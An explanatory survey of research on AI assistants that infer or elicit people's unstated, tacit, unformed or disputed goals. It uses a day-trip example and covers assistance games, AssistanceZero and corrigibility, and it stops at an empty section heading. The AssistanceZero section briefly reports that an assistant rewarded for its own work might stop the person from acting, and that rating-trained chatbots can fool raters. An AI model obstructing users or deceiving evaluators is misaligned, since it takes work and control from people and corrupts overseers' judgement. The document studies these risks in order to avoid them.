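# How AI assistants can help when people's goals are unstated, unformed or disputed

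## What it means for a goal to be unspecified

People ask AI assistants for help with things they could not fully describe, such as a holiday, a new kitchen or the opening of a novel. The request names a task but leaves out much of what would make the result good. Sometimes the person has just not mentioned it. In other cases they can't put it into words, haven't made up their mind, or disagree about it with someone whose opinion matters. Researchers in machine learning, design and human-computer interaction have proposed quite different ways for an assistant to respond.

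*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) describes a traveller who has one day in a foreign city and wants to enjoy it. The traveller has at most 12 hours and must choose which of the city's 100 sights to see. A computer would be good at this if it had a way to score trips, but the score would depend on the traveller's preferences, such as how many museums to visit, whether more would be fine with some shopping in between, or whether the shopping should wait until the end of the day. Most people could not state these preferences before they had looked at what the city offers. They also cannot look at every possible trip, since 100 sights allow 2^100 different selections, about 10^30. Most of those would not fit into a day, but the ones that would are still too many to examine.

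### Four kinds of unspecified goal

A goal is *unstated* when the user has it and could describe it, but the assistant doesn't know it. For example, a traveller may be vegan and not have said so. The assistant could find out by asking one question about food, or might infer it from her past restaurant bookings if it has access to them. It is harder for the assistant to notice that there is something to ask about. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI systems on shopping and travel tasks, includes simulated customers with unstated goals, such as a buyer of running shoes who gives a size only when the system asks for one.

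Another traveller can recognise a good day but cannot say what makes it good. Her goal is *tacit*, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote about things that people know but cannot put into words, such as how they keep their balance on a bicycle, or how they recognise a face when any description of it would fit millions of others. In one of his examples, the British police kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness who could not describe a face could still pick the slides closest to it, and the police put a likeness together from her choices.

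The traveller is in a similar position. If the assistant asks what she wants, she may say "something relaxed, with a bit of culture", which describes thousands of trips; if it shows her two complete plans, she may pick one at once. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) similarly used people's comparisons to teach AI systems behaviour that people could recognise as right but not necessarily demonstrate. Recognition also depends on how something is shown. Polanyi recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about. Likewise, a bare list of five sights may not appeal to a traveller, while the same five on a map with walking times would.

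A goal is *unformed* when the person has not yet settled it and works it out only while exploring the problem. This traveller has not decided whether the day is for rest, food, famous paintings or something else, so asking her will not produce an answer. She needs options to look at and time to react to them. *AcCoRD* gives a shopping example in which a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates cannot request them, and wants them only after the assistant mentions a shoe that has them.

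In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that exploration can shape an unspecified goal. It may refine the goal, as when a traveller's "a restful day" becomes "two museums at most and a long lunch". Or it may change what counts as success, as when the traveller drops the sights and decides to spend the day in one neighbourhood. They argue that better inference helps when a goal already exists but is hard to express, but cannot replace the process that forms a new one. In their thought experiment, somebody asks for an image of a modern coffee shop. An AI system correctly predicts that after much exploring this person would come to prefer a warm neighbourhood café, and produces that image immediately. The person may still reject it, because they never made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. How often people behave like this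 is an empirical question, and some might be persuaded just by seeing the café. Still, the example shows that an AI system can predict what somebody would come to prefer without leading them to prefer it.

Users leave some details open because any reasonable choice will do. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) does not count these as unformed goals. If the traveller has no preference between two bakeries on the same street, an assistant that asks her to choose is a nuisance. But if she would accept some alternatives and reject others when shown them, the choice matters to her even though she has not made it yet.

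A goal is *contested* when people planning together want different things. If the traveller has a companion, she may want to visit the Louvre while he wants to sit by the river. Each may know exactly what they want and have said so, but the assistant still has no shared goal to plan the day around. Asking more questions will only reveal the disagreement in more detail. The pair need a way to decide, perhaps by splitting the day or taking turns, and some view of what would be fair. Neither Ram and colleagues nor *AcCoRD* has a category for contested goals, since both consider one user at a time.

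The builders of existing systems already treat some of these cases differently. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that a system usually proposes an interpretation for users to correct if its design assumes they have a settled aim but have expressed it badly, and usually generates candidates if its design assumes they are undecided. The review coded what each design assumed about its users, so it is evidence of how builders think but provides little evidence of whether the help worked. It also found that most systems commit to one method and do not switch when the user's needs change. That is awkward because a person who asks only for a nice day out can be silent about being vegan, unable to describe the right pace, undecided between art and food, and at odds with her companion, all at once.

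### The people and the basic terms

The *user* is whoever works with the assistant. A user who makes something for others, such as an architect or engineer, is a *designer*, and the people who will use or live with the result are *end users*. The *developer* is the person or company that builds the assistant. A traveller planning her own day is both user and end user. De Peuter and colleagues also call her a designer, because they use the day trip as a stand-in for professional design work. When a tour guide plans the day for a group, the guide is the user and the group members are the end users, and the guide and the group may disagree about what a good day is.

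A *reward function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the goal. De Peuter and colleagues call it a utility function. In their version of the day trip, the number is a weighted combination of two scores, one for cost and one for enjoyment, which depends on the time spent at sights and the time spent walking. The assistant can be ignorant of the goal in two ways. It may not know how much weight the traveller puts on cost, or its formula may lack a term. For example, no weighting of cost and enjoyment can express the requirement that lunch be vegan.

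To learn a reward function from someone's behaviour, an assistant needs a *user model*, a model of how the person's goals, limits and habits produce that behaviour. In Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity*, De Peuter explains that human mistakes come from biases and from limits on memory and attention, so they are not random. A traveller who turns down every change to her plan may love the plan, or she may just be sticking with what is familiar. In the second case, an assistant that takes all behaviour at face value will wrongly conclude that she loves the plan.

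*Elicitation* means getting people to express goals or values through questions, comparisons or examples. It is one remedy for an unspecified goal, but De Peuter and colleagues point out that a goal of any complexity can take hundreds of questions to elicit, and that methods based on comparing candidate solutions generally assume the goal doesn't change during the process.

The last term is *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a person makes decisions, or can correct them, while the system works. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use it more strictly, only for a person whose contribution is necessary for the process to produce a decision. By their definition, a traveller who has to approve each booking is in the loop, while one who can only step in and cancel is "on the loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*,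 argue that the label is often misapplied, because in several systems described this way the person is in control and the AI supports them. They add that evaluations of such systems tend to measure the AI and neglect the human expert.

### Wicked problems and uncertain software

In 1973, before AI assistants existed, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that public policy problems differ in kind from problems in chess or mathematics. A chess problem has a statement everyone accepts and a test for whether it is solved, while urban poverty has neither. Whether people describe poverty as a lack of income, skills or jobs depends on the remedy they have in mind, so stating the problem already means taking a side on the solution. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked". They have no definitive formulation and no clear point at which the work is finished, and people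 with different interests will judge the same answer differently.

Two travellers who want to spend the day differently face a mild form of wicked problem, but they can try out solutions more easily than planners can. Rittel and Webber stressed that attempts to solve a wicked problem have lasting effects, so a city cannot build a motorway just as an experiment. A traveller can look at twenty plans and discard them all. Much of what an assistant can do for an unformed goal depends on being able to test options this easily.

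Software engineers faced a narrower problem in the 1990s, when programs began to guess what office workers wanted and often guessed badly. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for programs that share a task with their user, where either can take the next step. Five of them directly concern the user's goals. A program should take account of its uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting under that uncertainty, ask when the answer would resolve something important, do less when it is less sure, and let the user refine what it has done. The other seven say that a program should improve on doing the job by hand, time its help well, be simple to start and stop, limit the harm from wrong guesses, behave courteously, remember recent exchanges and keep learning. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read a user's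 email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. When a message gave no clear day or hour, LookOut opened the calendar at a suitable week and left the rest to the user.

Horvitz turned the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing into a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the user has a certain goal. The expected value of acting is then

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, goal present) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, goal absent),

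where u is the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks whichever option comes out highest. Suppose an assistant is wondering whether to book a museum ticket, with these made-up values:

| | Traveller wants the museum | Traveller does not |
|---|---|---|
| Book the ticket | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

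The assistant should do nothing if *p* is below one third, ask if it is between one third and seven ninths (about 78%), and book if it is higher. If the traveller is busy and a question would annoy her, both values in the middle row fall and asking is best over a narrower range of *p*.

This account works well when a goal is unstated. It is less useful when the goal is disputed or unformed, because *p* is a probability about what someone wants. When two travellers disagree, the assistant must first specify whose wish it is estimating. When the traveller has not decided what she wants from the day, there may be no fact yet for *p* to describe, and the values for asking hold only if she can answer.

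### Why "state the goal, then solve for it" fails

According to De Peuter and colleagues, most design tools treat communicating the goal and solving the problem as separate jobs. This is appealing because a solver can work alone once the goal is fixed. The separation works well enough for part of the day trip. After the traveller has chosen her sights, De Peuter and colleagues' system automatically puts them in an order that keeps the walking short, since nobody needs to reflect on whether they want the shorter route. Fourati and colleagues say the same of converting units and formatting references.

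Choosing the sights is different, because the traveller would have to fill in a form about museums, money and walking before she had seen any trips. The solver would then return the trip with the highest score, so any mistake in the form would affect her day. A powerful solver can make this worse, because it searches for extremes. If she has rated museums highly but forgotten to mention that they tire her, the best-scoring plan may contain eight of them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives the same warning about hand-written reward functions, which often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the people who wrote them.

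She could correct the form and run the solver again. De Peuter and colleagues call this trial and error optimisation and report that it seldom leads to a good description of the goal. If her goal is unformed, she also has to fill in the form too early, because she can only work out what she wants by looking at trips. For example, she might add the Eiffel Tower, notice that the Quai Branly Museum is close by, and begin to think of an afternoon along the river, which she hadn't had in mind when she started. A plainer problem arises with two travellers, who would fill in the form differently.

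Researchers disagree about what should replace the two steps. Some want the assistant to infer the goal from what a person does and act on it, while staying open to correction. De Peuter and colleagues propose that it suggest changes to the plan and leave each decision to the person. Others emphasize asking questions and working out which ones are worth the interruption. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) is about assistants that show options to help people with only a general direction find out what they want. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls for an explicit record of people's goals that changes as the goals do. Other researchers work on assistants that help groups whose members want different things reach a decision they can accept.

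## Inferring the goal from behaviour and acting on it

People's actions show much of what they want. A traveller who adds two museums to her plan and deletes a boat ride has given an assistant evidence about her goal without being asked. On one view, the assistant should use every such action to update the probability of each goal she might have, and act when it expects the benefit to outweigh the risk of being wrong.

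The main advantage of inferring the goal is that nobody has to write it down before seeing any trips. An assistant that remains unsure of the goal also has a reason to accept correction. If it books a museum and the user cancels, it should treat the cancellation as evidence that it misjudged her and plan differently from then on. A solver with a fixed formula would only give the new plan a lower score. Like Horvitz's program, the assistant also holds back when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious.

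### From hidden goals to a shared reward

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) develops this idea for a person who picks one goal from a finite list, such as which folder to save a file in. The assistant sees her actions but not the goal. After each action, it multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. It then picks whichever option, including doing nothing, has the best average result across the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

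In one of their tests, players crossed a grid to collect wood, food or gold and had to open a door at every step. The assistant could open one of the four doors around the player in advance. It saved twelve graduate students more than half their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

A wrong guess in this game does no harm, because the player can open another door. Fern and colleagues proved that a simple assistant makes few mistakes in tasks of this kind if the person accepts every helpful action. Each rejected guess removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with 100 equally likely goals the assistant can guess wrong at most six times. The bound does not cover actions that cannot be undone, such as buying the traveller a non-refundable museum ticket.

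Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, while *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated her as a second player. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. A robot should not simply adopt that function as its own. If it learns from someone's morning routine that she wants coffee, it should not start wanting coffee itself. In the cooperative version, both players receive the person's reward but only she knows what earns it, so both benefit when she teaches and the robot learns.

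Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and the robot starts out considering every split of value between the two equally likely. If she makes two staples, the items she values most, the robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. People who know that an assistant is learning from them therefore have reason to act differently from people working alone, and a good user model has to allow for this.

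Finding the best pair of strategies exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires choosing an action for the person under every goal she might have, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of goals. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a calculation that avoids this growth and does not require the person to be perfectly rational. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) simplified the problem by fixing how the person behaves under each goal and solving only for the assistant's strategy.

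### The assistance game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by the following parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world, such as the current draft of the day's plan;
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- Θ, the possible goals, of which θ is the actual one;
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both receive for their actions in state *s*;
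- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability that those actions lead to state *s*′;
- *p*(*s*₁, θ), the probability of each starting state and goal;
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The person knows θ from the start. Her policy, πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ), gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. The assistant's policy, πᴿ, can depend on everything that has happened so far but not on θ. The value of the two policies together is the expected sum of rewards:

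J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ) ].

With πᴴ fixed, the person no longer adapts to the assistant's strategy. She becomes part of the environment, with known odds of doing one thing or another. That leaves one decision-maker who can see the plan but not the goal behind it. Such a problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of planning with incomplete information. The assistant can summarise what it has learned about the goal in a belief *b*, which is a probability for each θ, and Bayes' rule updates that belief after each of the person's actions:

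*b*′(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ).

Because the assistant maximises reward over the whole sequence, its best action may be one that earns nothing now but reveals something about θ. If the user model, πᴴ, is wrong, the assistant's belief about θ will be wrong however good its planning is.

### A worked example: booking the museum

Suppose the assistant considers two goals, "prefers museums" and "prefers landmarks", and gives each a probability of 0.5. The kind of sight the traveller prefers is worth 1 more to her than the other. When she chooses between a museum and a landmark, she picks each with probability proportional to exp(β*u*), where *u* is its value to her and β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the kind she prefers.

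With β = 1, a traveller who prefers museums picks the museum about 73% of the time, and one who prefers landmarks picks it 27% of the time. One museum choice raises the belief in "prefers museums" from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. With β = 0.2, those rates are 55% and 45%, so the same two choices raise the belief only to 0.60.

Now the assistant can book a museum ticket. A right booking scores 1 and a wrong one scores −2. If the assistant believes with probability *p* that the booking is right, the expected score for booking is *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds.

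| Museum choices so far | Belief if β = 1 | Value of booking | Belief if β = 0.2 | Value of booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.19 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.64 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

If the traveller's β is 0.2 but the assistant assumes 1, it books after two museum choices, expecting to gain 0.64 when the correct expected gain is −0.20. A traveller who prefers landmarks but chooses this unreliably will pick two museums in a row about 20% of the time, while the assistant estimates the chance at 7%. If the assistant instead assumes 0.2 when β is 1, it waits for four museum choices in a row before booking, although booking would have been worthwhile after one.

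Waiting can also be better than acting, even when acting has a positive expected value. With β = 1, booking after a single museum choice is worth 0.19. If the tickets won't sell out, waiting for one more choice is worth 0.39, because the traveller will probably pick a museum again, and if she picks a landmark the assistant can avoid a mistaken booking. If the last ticket is about to go, the assistant should book now. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off for an assistant that watches someone assemble coloured blocks. If the assistant infers the goal late, there is little left to help with, but an early wrong inference brings large penalties when it has to change course.

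An assistant can sometimes start helping before it is sure of the person's goal, without committing to one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) tested this in puzzles with doors, keys and gems. In one puzzle, the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach. An assistant that minimised the expected cost across goals kept both likely goals reachable. Drawing a goal at random from the assistant's beliefs and pursuing it was less safe. But minimising expected cost depends on accurate goal inferences. It failed in the one problem of a set where those inferences were inaccurate, while the random draws sometimes helped.

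### AssistanceZero

Most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. In it, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the design. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each cell is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can help dig the foundation while knowing little about the goal, but it needs to know much more to help with the final decorations.

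Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts an assistant's behaviour directly according to the rewards it receives, but it barely helped. The rewards depended partly on what the simulated person did, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

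The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using a neural network to search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search depends on being given the rules and the score. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next action and the probability of each block type at every location. The search uses these predictions to simulate what would follow from each possible action. The network is then trained on the search results, and the cycle repeats.

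The comparison below uses a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate human players, and houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

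The choice of simulated person greatly affected how well the assistants performed. Two of the user models learned to build as efficiently as possible. They finished houses much faster than real players, predicted real players' actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. This is the same problem as the wrong β in the museum example, on a larger scale: an assistant that assumes its user is too rational infers too much from each action. The best assistants came from a user model that combined some planning with imitation of five recorded players. With that model, AssistanceZero cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper cut them only to 241.

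Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove other wrong blocks by itself.

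This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal quickly enough to be useful. But the players saw the target house as a transparent blueprint, so each had a complete goal that the assistant hadn't been told. The study did not test tacit, unformed or contested goals. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since anyone could break a wrong block.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and a chatbot can earn a good rating by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so fooling them gains nothing. This holds in the Minecraft training because the program that gives rewards has the blueprint, but there is no such blueprint when an assistant helps plan a stranger's holiday. In their sketch of how to train language models this way, Laidlaw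 and colleagues propose using written task descriptions and a second language model to judge whether the assistant has completed the tasks. The protection against deception would then depend on the quality of the descriptions and the judge.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has since adapted the framework to language-model agents, with goals in ordinary language and conversation as one of the possible actions. In its tests, the assistant's user model differs from the program that plays the user, which is more realistic because no assistant will have an exact model of its users.

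### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero performs well in one game but has no guarantee of doing so in others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for assistance that repeats over many rounds. For example, the traveller might take many day trips with the same assistant. Each morning she knows what she is in the mood for, but the assistant never observes this directly. She makes a first choice, the assistant responds, and both find out how good the result was.

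The benchmark is the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight, one for what the traveller chooses in each mood and one for how the assistant responds to each choice. With ten moods, ten choices and ten responses, there are already 10^20 pairs, too many for an algorithm to try them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both sides whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Over *T* rounds, the total reward falls short of about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the benchmark by an amount that grows roughly like *T*^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides share a code from the start, the shortfall grows only like √*T*, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

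The 63% figure comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's rule is a list of entries such as "if she picks a museum first, add a café". A new entry helps only in moods that the existing entries serve badly, so it adds less to a long list than to a short one. Mathematicians call functions with this property submodular, and known algorithms can efficiently get at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value in problems of this type. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every assistance game unless RP = NP. If RP did equal NP, a large class of problems would all have fast randomised algorithms, which most computer scientists believe is not the case.

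The limit concerns the worst case, and many games may be easier. A more practical weakness of the guarantee is that the person must also follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which few travellers will do. Her moods may change from day to day, but they must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what she wants later.

### Correcting the assistant in one move

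Even when an assistant updates its beliefs correctly, the user may still be unable to correct it in time. Suppose the traveller's plan has two free slots. She will fill one, and then the assistant will fill the other. She wants two museums, but the assistant gives that a probability of only 0.2 and gives 0.8 to one museum and one landmark in either order. If she picks a museum, the probability of "two museums" rises only to one third, because someone who wanted two museums would certainly pick one, but someone who wanted one of each would also do so half of the time. The assistant therefore adds a landmark. If she picks a landmark, only one slot is left, so she can't get two museums that way either.

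Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a block-building task with the same structure and call the problem an inference ceiling. If the probability of "two museums" starts below one third, the traveller can't get the second museum with her one move. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because picking a museum is perfectly rational under either goal.

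In their solution, the assistant considers what else she could have done. A traveller who wanted one of each could have made that clear by picking the landmark. Since she picked a museum, she probably wants two. To reason this way, the assistant models a person who chooses her actions based on how a simpler assistant would probably respond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint play if each goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by signalling. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The resulting assistant is *corrigible*, or open to correction, because the person can steer it to any goal whatever it believed beforehand.

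The method relies on people choosing actions that signal what they want. A traveller who wants one of each but happens to pick the museum first will now get two museums, whereas the ordinary assistant would have got it right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that, even if the user model is inaccurate, their assistant gives people more control because it reacts more strongly to what they do. That is a fair answer when the traveller gets another turn, but it is less convincing in a two-slot plan. They also checked the method only by calculation on the block game, so it remains unknown how often real people would send the right signal.

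### Can behaviour separate goals from biases?

All of these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner represents all the person's rationality and biases, and turns the reward function into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

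A traveller who always picks museums may love them and choose well, may not care where she goes and pick them from habit, or may hate them and reliably choose what she likes least. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The formula exp(β*u*) has the same problem. Reversing the signs of both β and *u* leaves every probability unchanged, and so does dividing β by five and multiplying the difference in value by five. The booking example avoided this by fixing the difference at 1 and assuming that β was positive.

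Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and "she does this and wants nothing" adds hardly anything to that minimum. Reversing both signs in an explanation that most people would find reasonable produces another of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture, and argue informally, that the reasonable explanation is much longer than the shortest ones because it needs much more information, including the exact strength of each bias. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will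 pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. An assistant could use these "normative assumptions" too. Fern and colleagues already relied on one when they assumed that people mostly choose well. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the theorem doesn't rule out goal inference, but someone, usually the developer, has to choose the assumptions.

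Other researchers try to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah described this approach on the podcast AXRP (2020), using the example of people who give the future less weight than they rationally should. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory and estimates those limits while the people act, so that an assistant can decide when to step in. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) does something similar for an assistant that gives advice. These methods narrow the problem by specifying in advance what form a bias can take. They can distinguish a forgetful traveller from one with unusual tastes only if forgetfulness is among the specified biases.

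The Minecraft experiment suggests a more direct remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each recorded player a house to build, so they knew both the goal and the behaviour and could learn how one leads to the other. This gets around the theorem because it adds information that behaviour alone does not contain. It works only if people pursue their own goals much as they pursue assigned ones. That seems reasonable for laying blocks but less so for a holiday, where someone might move efficiently through an assigned list of sights but dawdle through her own.

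In everyday help, it is harder to decide between plausible explanations for a person's choice, such as taste and habit, than to rule out the extreme ones. No developer would build an assistant on the assumption that people hate whatever they choose.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals the assistant considers. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the set of goals in advance and that it is unclear how an assistant could learn the set from observation. They add that a designer can often list enough goals for the help to be useful, even if the list is incomplete.

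Suppose the traveller picks museums only because it is raining. An assistant that considers only two possible goals, "prefers museums" and "prefers landmarks", will be 98% sure of museums after four such choices, with β = 1. When the sun comes out, it will book a fifth museum, because each choice has made it more certain of the wrong goal. If it had also considered "wants to stay dry", the weather would have helped it distinguish that goal from a preference for museums.

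One remedy is for the assistant to notice when no goal on its list fits the person's behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing if it saw actions that were improbable under every goal. That protects people who behave oddly by the assistant's standards, but it wouldn't protect the traveller in the rain, whose choices fit "prefers museums" perfectly. Asking her why she keeps picking museums might reveal her actual goal, if the answer is worth the interruption.

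A much larger set of goals also helps. The Minecraft assistant could represent any arrangement of blocks that fits in the grid, and goals expressed in ordinary language can cover nearly anything a person could ask for. But an assistant can still give almost no probability to a goal it can represent. An assistant trained only on houses would probably be slow to recognise that somebody is building a boat.

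Even a long list of possible goals does not help if the traveller has not yet decided what she wants, because the assistance game assumes that her goal, θ, exists before she acts. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out that methods which treat people's choices as nearly optimal can fail while they are still learning what they want. The traveller may visit her first museum to find out whether she likes museums, and an assistant that takes the visit as a preference could fill the rest of her day with museums.

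## Leaving decisions to the person: advice and wider options

If an assistant misreads one museum visit and books a traveller a whole day of museums, she has to notice the mistake and undo it. If it had only suggested a second museum, she could have ignored it. Some researchers conclude that an assistant should leave decisions to the person while it is unsure of her goal. It can still give advice based on its best guess, or make more outcomes available to her without guessing which she wants.

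### Suggestions the traveller can ignore

De Peuter and colleagues call their form of advice *AI-assisted design*. In each round, the assistant suggests one change to the plan and shows its consequences. If it suggests adding the Eiffel Tower to a traveller's trip, it shows her the new route on a map, the extra distance and the extra cost. She accepts the suggestion or makes a change of her own, and the assistant learns about her goal from what she does. Seeing the consequences should also help her choose what she prefers, which makes her choices better evidence of her goal.

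In 200 simulated runs of the day trip, travellers who received suggestions found better plans, and found them sooner, than travellers who worked alone. The test favoured the assistant, since every simulated traveller followed a user model that the assistant already considered possible.

De Peuter and Kaski (2023) developed the idea into *AI-advised decision-making* in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never seen this person solve a problem like this one, so it starts out ignorant of both her goal and her biases. Each round goes as follows:

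1. The person picks the best action she can think of. Better actions are more likely, as in the exp(β*u*) formula for choosing museums.
2. She compares her choice with the assistant's suggestion and may switch.
3. In a design task, she also compares the result with leaving the plan alone.
4. The assistant sees what she did and updates its probabilities for each goal and each bias.
5. It plans its next suggestion.

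The probability of switching in step 2 is

p(*a* → *a*′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [*Q*(*a*′) − *Q*(*a*)])),

where *a* is the action she picked, *a*′ is the suggestion, *Q* is the value she expects from an action and whatever follows it, and β₂ measures how reliably she recognises the better of the two. De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ at ten times the β for her own first choice, because judging a suggestion is easier than thinking of one. With β₂ = 20, a typical value in their simulations, she accepts a suggestion that improves on her own choice by 0.1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. She accepts one that is no better than her own choice half of the time, and one that is worse by 0.1 only 12% of the time. Trips in their test score between 0 and 1. A gain of 0.1 corresponds to 72 more minutes at sights that match her interests perfectly, provided that the cost doesn't bother her.

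### Telling a habit from a taste

About half of the simulated travellers had an *anchoring* bias, a reluctance to move far from the current plan. They refused to consider suggestions to add any sight more than 500 metres from their route.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the traveller likes museums and, independently, a 50% chance that she is anchored in this way. It suggests a museum two kilometres away, which would be worth 0.1 to her if she likes museums and −0.1 if she doesn't. She declines. An assistant that doesn't consider anchoring would lower its probability that she likes museums from 50% to 12%. One that allows for anchoring would lower it only to 37%, and would raise its probability that she is anchored from 50% to 67%.

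The assistant might next suggest a museum around the corner, which an anchored traveller would still consider. If she accepts, the probability that she likes museums rises to 81%, and the probability that she is anchored rises to 83%. This works only because anchoring is one of the biases the developer specified.

To choose a suggestion, the assistant uses its current beliefs to draw a possible traveller with particular tastes and biases, and simulates how she would respond now and in later rounds. It repeats this 750,000 times with different draws and makes the suggestion with the best average result. This favours suggestions that different kinds of traveller would respond to differently, because the response will improve later advice.

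### The day trip and the bakery

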